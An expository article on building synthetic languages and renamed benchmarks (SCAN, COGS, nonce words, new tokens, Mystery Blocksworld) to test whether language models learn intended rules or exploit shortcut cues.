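# Designing synthetic languages that deny language models shortcuts

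## What shortcuts are and why researchers invent languages to exclude them

A synthetic language is text that a computer program generates from a vocabulary and rules chosen by a researcher. Researchers use such languages to study language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular to test whether a model has learned a specific rule. This is hard to test with ordinary text because a word, phrase or sentence length may happen to go with the right answer, and a model that has picked up on the coincidence can score as well as one that has learned the rule. In a synthetic language, the researcher decides which regularities exist and can try to leave only the one under study.

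### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the pieces "un", "believ" and "able" as an example. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, using a vocabulary that stays fixed once training begins. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it computes with. Training adjusts these lists, and tokens with related meanings end up near each other, as *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes.

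The training task is to predict the next token. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p approaches zero. The training program adds up the penalties over many texts and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to lower the total. Pretraining runs this procedure on a vast collection of documents, mostly from the internet, starting from random parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with their correct answers. A natural-language model is one pretrained on large amounts of human text.

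The penalty does not depend on why a prediction was right. Suppose a model must choose between two answers and has no information about either. It gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average penalty is 0.693 (using natural logarithms). If the answer containing the word "not" is correct 61% of the time, the model can lower its average penalty to 0.669 by giving that answer a probability of 0.61. The gain is small, but the model only has to detect one word to get it, and training will push the parameters toward it even if that word has nothing to do with the question. Training that rewards successful actions has the same weakness. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes software agents that learned to call a search tool whenever a planted cue appeared.

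### Cues, shortcuts and the hidden rule

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives an example of a shortcut in natural text. The researchers filtered a set of restaurant reviews, keeping only the positive ones that mention the ambiance and the negative ones that do not. The model's task was to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. That distinction is the hidden rule, meaning the relation between input and answer that the researcher wants the model to learn. The mention of ambiance is a cue, which is any observable feature of the text that is statistically related to the right answer. The model learned to predict a positive rating whenever "ambiance" appeared, so the cue became a shortcut, a cue that a model uses in place of the hidden rule.

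A test set drawn from the filtered reviews would not have exposed this. The cue and the rule agree in all of those reviews, so a model that looks only for "ambiance" would get a perfect score. Separating the cue from the rule requires the kind of review that the filter removed, such as one that raves about the food but never mentions the room. The researchers kept 4,279 of these counterexamples for testing.

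*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the problem, using the toy example of a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test with pictures sampled the same way could have distinguished them. Researchers usually create training and test data by splitting one collection at random, so any accidental pattern in the training data also appears in the test data. The remedy is a shifted test, which keeps the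 intended rule but changes how the examples are sampled.

Geirhos and colleagues point to the usual penalty to explain why a network learns location when it could also learn shape. Once the cue yields confident correct answers, the penalty is near zero and little remains to push the parameters toward the rule. The methods that adjust the parameters also favor simple functions. A count of tokens is simple, unlike the shape of a chain of deductions, and *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses this distinction to separate superficial from structural features. More data of the same kind does not help much, since it usually carries the same biases.

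A dataset can contain cues that nobody planted. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks which of two further statements links them. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. But when only one of the two statements contained "not", choosing that one was right 61% of the time, and "not" was only the strongest of many such cue words. When Niven and Kao hid the claim and the reason, BERT still reached 71%. They then added a second version of every argument, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that "not" no longer predicted the answer. On the new test, BERT's best score was 53% and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

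The same ambiguity remains in models newer than BERT. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tests eight models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its 368 new items come from Wikipedia text too recent for any of the models to have seen. Some imitate MNLI, a popular older dataset in which words like "not" and "never" often give contradictions away, while others avoid the known cues. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, every model kept more of its advantage over guessing on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tried. Current models therefore use the cues, but they can also manage without them, since the same models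 got 93–98% of the cue-free items right when the text was intact. An MNLI score doesn't show whether a model relied on the cues. The exact percentages are uncertain because a single volunteer labelled most of the items and the cue-free sentences were also longer.

On harder problems, it can be difficult to agree on what counts as a shortcut. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had an automatic judge read frontier models' solutions to difficult science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, it classed 8.2–44.1% of the correct answers as products of guessing, search or some other shortcut. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six consecutive ones gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count that as a shortcut, but one could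 well disagree, because a number has only one prime factorization and a matching product therefore proves the answer correct. Whether the method is a shortcut depends on what the problem was meant to test, which benchmarks made from natural material seldom define exactly. In a synthetic language, the researcher writes the hidden rule as code, so there is at least no dispute about what the rule is.

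### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known early language of this kind for neural networks, to test whether networks recombine parts they already know. A person who learns the new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". SCAN has 13 words and 6 actions, and the task is to translate commands into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The grammar produces 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

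Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and have since been largely replaced by transformers. When the commands were split at random between training and testing, the best network got 99.8% right. Then they withheld particular combinations from training. When networks were trained on every command needing up to 22 actions and tested on commands needing 24 to 48, the best got 20.8% right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. On commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right.

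The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%, because the left-turn action also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it combined with other actions. They had seen the JUMP action only with the bare command. Adding 8 composed "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks did generalize, but they needed many similar examples, whereas a learner applying a rule would have needed only the new word.

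Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed in *Jump to better conclusions* that the invented language SCAN does not always require the generalization it was built to test. They reversed the task, so that models had to recover commands from actions, and found that a good score on SCAN did not ensure a good score on the reversed task.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the idea closer to English by using a grammar for a fragment of English and pairing each sentence with a logical formula for its meaning. "A cat smiled" becomes a statement that there is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event. The training data deliberately withhold some combinations. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but never as an object, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 such cases, with 1,000 test sentences each. Models that started from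 random parameters scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the withheld combinations. They found familiar words in new roles easier than new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training, where accuracy was at or near zero.

Later work has partly closed these gaps. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) reports that many methods achieve near-perfect scores, though they rely on extra training data or purpose-built architectures. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences. Pretraining on natural text helps unevenly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two natural-language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and got 81–84%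 on COGS but only 12–23% on SCAN's length test. Both are small models from 2024, so the figures do not carry over to the strongest current ones. The COGS figure may also overstate generalization, because the models had seen the English words before, and scores fell when other researchers replaced the withheld words with unfamiliar strings.

### Three uses of a synthetic language

Training a small model from scratch gives the researcher the most control, because everything the model has learned comes from the synthetic language. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026) is a recent case. Its language has 180 tokens. The hidden rules involve 80 of them, divided into four equal categories, and the other 100 are fillers. The program shuffled the tokens' identification numbers so that neighboring numbers would not indicate a shared category. An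 experiment like this can show what a given kind of network can learn from a given kind of text and which cue it tends to use when several are available, but not how a model trained on a large part of the internet would behave.

Experiments that fine-tune a natural-language model are closer to the systems people use. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens. In the fine-tuning data, each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, always appeared in its own sentence pattern. The versions built to follow instructions were 92–94% accurate when a fact came in its usual pattern, but 40–51% accurate when it came in the pattern of another type. Accuracy was still 90–93% when key words were swapped for their opposites. On nonsense such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?",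 the fine-tuned models were right only 13–24% of the time, although the paper gives a striking example of a model that answers "France" to that question as well as to "Where is Paris located?"

So a model can pick up a cue from new data even after training on a great deal of natural text. When such a model succeeds on synthetic data, the success is hard to explain, because the model may have already known the answer or may have found a new shortcut in the data. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) raises the second possibility about earlier work that reported dramatic gains from fine-tuning on synthetic data about cause and effect without checking where the gains came from.

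Researchers can also put the invented language in the prompt, without changing the model. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) asked models for a twenty-sentence story in a new language with strict grammatical rules. Some versions of the language were identical to English apart from the invented rule. This method works on any model that accepts a prompt, including those with private parameters. It shows whether a model can follow a rule that probably wasn't in its training data, but not how the model acquired that ability. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the wording of the prompt may have caused them or the words' existing associations may have interfered.

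Designing these languages involves a tradeoff between control and realism. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) notes that a grammar written from scratch gives better control but may lack properties of real language, while an altered natural corpus keeps both the richness and the biases of the original. This tradeoff raises the questions of how to build a language in which only the hidden rule leads to the answer, and what researchers can infer about natural-language models from results on such a language. Some researchers now test the second question directly. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) ran the same word-order experiments on 192 artificial languages and on natural ones to see whether the findings agreed.

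## Writing a generator that separates meaning from wording

A generator is a program that produces examples in a synthetic language. For each example, it samples a situation, applies the hidden rule to get the answer, and then writes the situation out as text. Because it determines the situation and the answer before the wording, the researcher can vary the wording without affecting the answer.

A simple example is a language about travel between three places, A, B and C. One-way links can run in either direction between any two places, so six links are possible. Each text contains a list of the existing links and a question about whether a traveler can get from A to B. Under the hidden rule, the answer is yes if there is a link from A to B, or if there are links from A to C and from C to B. Each link is either present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible maps, few enough to check one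 by one.

### From a map to a text

The generator first draws a map. Suppose it picks two links, A to C and C to B. It applies the rule in code and records the answer, yes. Next it assigns names, say Tavmor for A, Pelisk for B and Ondrel for C. Then it chooses a surface form, which is one of several ways to write the same fact ("A road leads from Tavmor to Ondrel" or "Ondrel lies at the end of a road from Tavmor"). Finally it shuffles the statements and adds the question:

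> A road leads from Ondrel to Pelisk. A road leads from Tavmor to Ondrel. Can a traveler get from Tavmor to Pelisk?

If the map has a link from B to C instead of one from C to B, the same names and wording give a text whose answer is no:

> A road leads from Pelisk to Ondrel. A road leads from Tavmor to Ondrel. Can a traveler get from Tavmor to Pelisk?

The two texts contain exactly the same words, so a model that only counts words cannot tell them apart.

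Linguists make a similar distinction between the structure of a sentence and the words that express it. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, use Grammatical Framework, a programming language that keeps the two in separate files. The abstract syntax lists the categories and how they combine, for example that a noun phrase and a verb phrase make a sentence. The concrete syntax turns the resulting tree into words, such as "the man drinks a coffee". When they rebuilt COGS, they took the English grammar from an existing library and only had to write the part that produces the logical formulas. The program computes each formula from the sentence's tree, so the formula doesn't depend on word order. Earlier COGS generators matched variables to words by word order, which made them hard to extend to new kinds of sentence.

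Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, apply the same separation to long documents. Their program samples connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renames the people and places. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language model then writes documents from the renamed facts, and the program makes a second copy with the real names restored. The two collections differ only in their names, so if a model does better on the real names, the difference comes from what it already knew about them. The prose is more natural than template text, but the researcher has less control over it, and the model that writes it could add its own cues.

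The last decision is what to withhold from training. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), one invented fact is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data contain several paraphrases of that statement but no questions. The test consists of questions about what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether some wrong candidate does. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* withholds longer and more complex sentences. Its models train on sentences of 3–8 tokens, and the test sentences have up to 20 tokens, with more nouns and verbs to match up. In the three-place language, one could withhold some names, some surface forms or some of the 64 maps, and each choice tests something different.

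### Writing a grammar or altering a corpus

The three-place language is written from scratch. The alternative is to change a natural corpus by rule. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) calls these the bottom-up and top-down approaches.

*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* uses a written grammar to vary only word order. Its generator draws a sentence's tree from one base grammar, then reorders its parts using one of six orders of subject, object and verb and five two-way choices, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. This gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192 languages with the same trees at the same probabilities. The vocabulary is 50,000 invented words, some much more common than others, as in real languages.

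This grammar lacks meaning. In English, "eat" makes "apple" likely and "Tuesday" unlikely, but here the verb doesn't affect which nouns go with it. As a result, verbs were the hardest part of the sentence to predict in the artificial languages and subjects were the easiest, the reverse of the pattern in natural languages. A grammar also contains only the constructions its author thought of.

Altering an existing corpus keeps its meanings and variety, but some of the alterations are wrong. Xu and colleagues started from English and Japanese text. Their program parses each sentence, finds a pair such as a preposition and its noun phrase, and swaps them, so that "in the house" becomes "the house in". When people checked the output, 95.8% of the swaps for English auxiliary verbs ("has", "will") were correct. For forms of "to be" and what follows them, 59.1% were correct in English and 55.0% in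 Japanese. A model might therefore do worse on the altered language only because it contains errors that the original doesn't. Xu and colleagues gave the unaltered text the same cleanup (lower case, no punctuation) and ran the experiment in both languages, but they say they can't entirely rule this out.

Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, combine the two methods. They reduce sentences from a 100-million-word English corpus to who did what to whom, then write those meanings out in 96 different grammars. In one of the languages, "He is looking for a book" becomes "He lookfors bookca", where "-ca" marks the object. The verbs keep realistic subjects and objects, and the grammar follows the researchers' rules. However, the procedure drops adjectives and auxiliaries. The content is also still English, which Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld note could make the more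 English-like grammars easier to learn, but they didn't test this. They also used a tokenizer trained on English, and how it splits the invented word forms may have affected the results.

A written grammar is usually a better starting point than an altered corpus for ruling out shortcuts. An altered corpus keeps every accidental pattern of the original except those the researcher knew to change, and nobody has a complete list of such patterns. The realism of an altered corpus matters more when the question is about natural language itself, as it is for Xu and colleagues.

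### Cues the generator can add

A language written from nothing has no cues left over from natural text, but the generator can easily add some. The three-place language could leak the answer in at least six ways:

| Cue | How it could give away the answer | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Particular names | Tavmor happens to be the starting point mostly in texts where the answer is yes | Draw names independently of the answer, and draw new ones for every text |
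| Order of statements | The program lists links in the order of the route when there is one | Shuffle the statements |
| Wording | One sentence pattern occurs mostly in "yes" texts | Choose the pattern at random, independently of the answer |
| Word overlap between question and text | Both names from the question appear in one statement mostly when a link runs from A to B | Include "no" maps with a link from B to A, and match "yes" and "no" texts on how often the names occur together |
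| Number of links | More links make a route more likely | Use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" texts at each link count, and drop maps with zero, five or six links, which allow only one answer |
| Links at the start or end point | If no link leaves A, or none arrives at B, the answer must be no | Add maps with a fourth place |

Names, statement order and wording are easy to control because the program adds them after computing the answer, so it can choose them at random, independently of the answer. In a small dataset, some name or pattern will still appear more often with one answer by chance, but writing out each map many times with different names reduces that risk. Word overlap and the number of links are harder to control because both they and the answer depend on the map. The researcher has to choose maps so that these cues no longer predict the answer, which is called balancing.

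Balancing can't fix the last cue in the table. With only three places, there is a route from A to B exactly when at least one link leaves A and at least one arrives at B. If there is no direct link, a link leaving A can only go to C and a link arriving at B can only come from C, so together they make a route. A model can therefore answer every three-place question correctly by checking the two endpoints, without joining links into a route. With a fourth place, D, this check can give the wrong answer. If the only links are A to C and D to B, both endpoints pass the check, but there is no route from A to B.

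Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a similar shortcut on larger maps. They trained small transformers to mark every pair of places with a route between them. The training maps were random, with 20 places and two-way links, and each was presented as a grid of ones and zeros instead of text. The transformers got nearly all new random maps completely right, but almost none of the maps made of two separate chains of ten places. Neither adding layers nor tuning the training settings helped.

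To find out why, Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer. They showed that what it learns has two parts, one that follows links from place to place and one that predicts a route whenever both places have many links. They also proved that a network with L layers can follow routes of at most 3ᴸ links, or 9 for two layers. If too many training maps have routes longer than this, training strengthens the link-counting part, because following links can't produce the right answers for those maps. When trained only on maps within the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned to follow links. Both sets of training data contained only correct answers, and the choice of maps determined which method the network learned.

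### Giving the model a fair chance

A researcher can also withhold too much. Suppose the training data leave out every map where the only route from A to B goes through C. In the remaining maps, the answer is yes exactly when there is a direct link, so a model that learns "look for a direct link" answers every training question correctly. It will then fail on the withheld maps. Since its rule and the correct one fit the training data equally well, the failure shows which rule the model tends to learn, not that it can't learn about indirect routes.

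Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalization being tested. They define this using a very simple learner, essentially a lookup table, that memorizes what each operation does to each kind of input. The training data are fair if the learner can use them to fill in every table entry the test needs. Withholding particular pairs of names in the three-place language meets this standard, because training shows how every name behaves in other pairs, but withholding every indirect route does not.

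By this standard, some of COGS is unfair. In its training data, phrases such as "on the plate" attach only to objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test puts them in subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025 that this task is not well-posed, partly because it becomes easy once some of the test sentences are added to the training data, and partly because it is easy for pretrained models, whose training text includes such subjects. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a result consistent with this view. Its system scored 100% on all 18 COGS categories that put familiar words in new roles, and 0% on this one. The paper attributes the failure to the training data, which never attach such a phrase to a noun on the subject side of the verb, so the system had no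 operation for it.

Moisio and colleagues think the fairness requirement is too strict. People understand subjects with structures they have never met before, so it seems reasonable to ask the same of a model. They also showed that a transformer can do the task without seeing the withheld structure. With only the basic kinds of noun phrase in the training data, accuracy was 1.7%, even after they enlarged the dataset to rule out an effect of size. They then added other kinds of noun phrase, in both subjects and objects. Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" raised accuracy to 16.8%, adjectives to 26.0%, relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") to 55.4% and plurals to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which don't add to the variety of noun phrases, made little difference (73.3%). Two invented constructions, such as "the dog a2 a deck", raised it to 92.4%. These have much the same structure as "the dog on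 a deck", so the last gain may be partly due to that resemblance as well as to variety.

They found the same pattern for single words in SCAN, where earlier networks had failed to combine "jump" with other words. Accuracy on "jump" rose from 3% with 10 extra nonsense verbs in the training data to 93% with 90.

The original COGS data don't establish that subjects and objects can contain the same kinds of phrase, so a model that treats them differently has made no mistake about anything it saw. But no finite set of examples excludes every other rule, so requiring the data to settle everything would leave little to test. Researchers can make sure that the training data contradict the obvious alternatives and give plenty of evidence about which parts are interchangeable. We can conclude little about transformers from a score of 1.7% if more varied sentences can raise it above 90%.

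The three-place language needs the same care. If a model trains only on three-place maps and then fails on four-place maps, it may have learned only to check whether both endpoints have links, which worked on every map it saw. The training data should therefore include some four-place maps where both endpoints have links but no route connects them, and the test can use other four-place maps left out of training.

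## Choosing names for models that already know words

When a network starts from random parameters, the names in a synthetic language hardly matter, because it has learned nothing about either "Paris" or "Tavmor". A natural-language model has been trained on a huge number of sentences containing "Paris". If the three-place language put Paris, London and Calais on its maps, the model could answer from what it learned in training about travel between them, without using the links in the text.

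Researchers can limit the influence of what a model already knows about words by using real words where their usual meaning doesn't apply, inventing nonce words, or adding new tokens to its vocabulary. Each method still leaves the model with something it learned in pretraining.

### Real words, nonce words and new tokens

Real words are the easiest names to use. A generator could call its places Chair, Forest and Spoon. No model was trained on text about a road from Chair to Forest, so facts about the world don't help, and common words are usually one token each, which keeps the names equally long. But the words keep their associations. "Chair" and "table" have similar embeddings, so a model might favor a link between two places because their names are related.

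A nonce word such as "bahufowu" has no associations as a whole, but the tokenizer splits it into pieces, and pretraining has already shaped the embedding of every piece. Those pieces can still carry hints. A name ending in "-ville" suggests a town and one ending in "-ium" suggests a metal, even if nobody has used either name before.

Whether such hints do harm depends on the hidden rule the model must learn. Gu and colleagues deliberately keep them when renaming people and places in Wikidata. Metrovale still looks like a city's name, and a renamed library still has a library's name, so readers can tell what kind of thing each name stands for as easily as they could with the real names. In a language where the model has to work out from the text which names are places, the same hints would reveal the answer.

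The number of tokens in a name can also become a cue. If a generator makes the names of places shorter than the names of people, a model can tell them apart by their token counts. The researcher can prevent this by drawing all names from one pool, then running the model's tokenizer over the list to check for differences in length and tokens that occur in only one category.

A researcher can avoid splitting a name into pieces by adding it to the model's vocabulary as a new token with its own embedding. The spelling then makes no difference, because the model receives only the embedding. This method requires access to the model's parameters, which rules out private models. The embedding also means nothing until further training adjusts it, and the choice of starting values can have a large effect.

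### How pretraining broke the control in COGS

The main comparison of nonce words and new tokens is a 2022 experiment on COGS, a benchmark that pairs English sentences with logical formulas. The COGS training data contain "hedgehog" only once, as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. For a network trained only on COGS, this controls how often the word has appeared and in which grammatical role.

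Pretraining removes both controls. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) studies T5, a Google model pretrained on a trillion tokens of English web text before it was trained on COGS. That text almost certainly contained the word "hedgehog" many times, sometimes as a grammatical object. The paper compares the problem to Jean Berko's 1958 experiment, which tested whether children know the English plural rule by asking them for the plural of an invented word, "wug". If Berko had used "slug", a child could have answered correctly by remembering "slugs".

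Kim and colleagues first replaced the withheld words with nonce strings, in both the sentences and the formulas. The strings were short (7 to 14 letters) or long (15 to 29), and either random ("dvalcxw") or alternating between consonants and vowels ("bahufowu"). They searched T5's pretraining text to make sure none of the strings occurred there. In a second experiment, they used 21 new tokens instead. The tokens' embeddings started as random numbers, started as the average of all existing embeddings plus some noise, or came from leftover slots that T5 had never used. The researchers trained each version five times and checked that the model had perfectly learned the training sentences containing the new words.

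They also added a control test, in which the withheld words appear in new sentences but in familiar positions. After training on "The bahufowu ate the cake", the model gets "The bahufowu ate the donut", so it has to handle an unfamiliar word but not in a new role. The table gives T5's accuracy on the whole generalization test, on the part that puts words in new roles, and on the control test.

| Form of the withheld words | Whole generalization test | Words in new roles | Words in familiar positions |
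|---|---|---|---|
| English words, as in ordinary COGS | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Long random strings | 68.1% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Short random strings | 69.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Long strings of consonants and vowels | 69.0% | 79.5% | 73.9% |
| Short strings of consonants and vowels | 64.2% | 74.0% | 69.9% |
| New tokens, random start | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New tokens, average start | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
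| New tokens, unused slots | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

With nonce strings, the score on the whole test was 14 to 19 points lower than on ordinary COGS. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated T5's ability to generalize. The control test suggests a narrower reading. In familiar positions, accuracy fell from 97% to 70–78%, and in new roles it fell from 96% to 74–80%. T5 therefore did about as well when it had to recombine the strings as when it didn't. It had trouble with the strings themselves, wherever they stood, and these figures give no sign of a separate difficulty with recombination. (The two tests use different sentences, so the slightly higher scores in new roles may mean nothing.)

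In familiar positions, long strings were 3 to 4 points easier for T5 than short ones. This is evidence against the explanation that T5 was misspelling the strings when it copied them into the formula. A single wrong letter makes the answer wrong, so misspelling should have made long strings harder.

New tokens gave a different result. With random starting values, T5 got 79% right in familiar positions, about the same as with nonce strings, but only 37% in new roles. This drop is a failure to recombine, because the tokens are equally unfamiliar in both tests. T5 wasn't avoiding the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers in the new-role test contained at least one. With the other two kinds of starting values, T5 got only 38–40% right even in familiar positions, so its scores of about 6% on the whole test reflect trouble with both the tokens and the new roles.

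A possible explanation, which Kim and colleagues didn't test, is that only one training sentence adjusts each new embedding, always in the same position, so nothing moves it closer to the embeddings of other nouns. But the pieces of a nonce word have already occurred in all kinds of positions.

One experiment tested whether pretraining causes the failure to generalize, using a smaller version of T5 and new tokens with random starting values. The network scored 75% on the whole generalization test without pretraining and 28% when fully pretrained. Without pretraining, every embedding is random at the start, so the new tokens start out like any other word.

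The versions in between don't form a clear trend. Accuracy fell to 52% as pretraining grew from zero to 50 million tokens, rose to 79% at 100 million and was 72% at one billion. The amount of pretraining correlated only weakly with the score (−0.29, p = 0.07). The gap between familiar positions and new roles was at most 8 points in every version except the fully pretrained one, where it was 48. That version was also trained on text from the web at large instead of Wikipedia. The experiment shows that full pretraining can make a model worse with new tokens, but it doesn't show that every increase in pretraining does.

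Renaming words can't control a model's exposure to sentence structures. To withhold deeply nested phrases from T5, a researcher would have to remove every sentence containing them from its pretraining text. In this case the exposure made little difference, because T5 hadn't learned the structures that COGS tests from pretraining. On ordinary COGS, the largest T5 model got 97% right on words in new roles but under 1% on new structures.

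### A replication, and some trouble with spaces

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) repeated the nonce-string experiment with more models and datasets. On COGS, T5 fell from 82.9% with English words to 50.0% with strings of alternating consonants and vowels and 48.0% with random strings. BART, also pretrained, fell from 78.6% to 44.5% and 33.5%. A transformer without pretraining barely changed, scoring 56.1% with English words and 57.6% and 56.6% with the strings. The choice of names therefore reversed the ranking, with T5 leading the transformer without pretraining by 27 points on English words and trailing it by about 8 on the strings.

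T5's drop was even larger on the version of SCAN that withholds combinations with "turn left", from 70% to 18–20%, while the untrained transformer fell from 65% to 60–62%. T5's drop was much smaller on GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about American geography, each paired with a database query. It lost 3 to 4 points on a random split and 11 on a split that tests new combinations. The effect of unfamiliar names in one language therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

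The COGS scores of 48–50% are well below the 64–69% that Kim and colleagues found for T5 with the same kinds of strings. Training time may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps on the renamed data and 60,000 on the original, whereas Sun and colleagues followed the original training method. They also didn't report a test with the strings in familiar positions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in T5's score came from the strings and how much from the new roles.

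Both groups also ran into a problem with spaces. T5's tokenizer treats a space as a character, so a word with a space before it and the same word without one are different tokens. Kim and colleagues found that if they added only the version without a space, the space before the word disappeared when the model's output was turned back into text. A scoring program that requires an exact match would then count correct answers as wrong. If they added only the version with a space, the tokenizer broke the new word into five pieces whenever it came first in a sentence.

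Scoring errors can be larger than the effect under study. When Sun and colleagues tested T5 on COGS, its accuracy was zero until they corrected for harmless differences in spacing, which raised it to 82.9%. Anyone who invents words for a pretrained model should convert some correct answers into tokens and back, then check that the scoring program still marks them correct.

### Planning puzzles with new names

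T5 and BART are several generations old. Experiments on newer models mostly put the renamed material in the prompt without changing the parameters, and the strongest models lose much less performance.

Planning puzzles are a popular test because a program can check every answer. In Blocksworld, a robot has to stack blocks in a given order. It can pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block, but only if nothing is on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different names. The prompt still states what each action requires and what it changes, so a solver that uses only these rules will do equally well on both.

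The name "Mystery Blocksworld" covers more than one test. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes a version whose new names include "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". These are English words with strong meanings that don't fit the actions, although the paper calls them abstract symbols. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) separates a deceptive version from a non-specific one, and other researchers use meaningless names. Scores from the different versions are not comparable, because the deceptive version requires a model to ignore what it knows about the words, while the others only require it to manage without such knowledge.

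Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld, the terms that describe the state of the blocks (such as "clear" or "on-table"). The possible moves and the best plans stayed the same. The share of valid plans from a language model fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model attempted every puzzle, but more of its plans contained actions that were malformed or not allowed at that point. A malformed action is a mistake in writing the plan down, so part of the drop may have little to do with planning.

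In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder puzzles and stronger models. They generated 360 new tasks of eight types, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks each model solved. Names make no difference to Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planning programs they ran for comparison.

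| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The models that solve more tasks also depend less on familiar names. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, so its score alone understates how much the familiar names helped it. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

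Random strings did not fully disguise the tasks. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognized the puzzle from its structure, for example identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban with no names left. It consistently recognized four of the eight types and never recognized the other four. It lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognized types and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost more on the types it didn't recognize. Memory of similar puzzles may have helped with some tasks, but it can't account for most of the score. A researcher who writes a new hidden rule has an advantage because there is no familiar puzzle to recognize.

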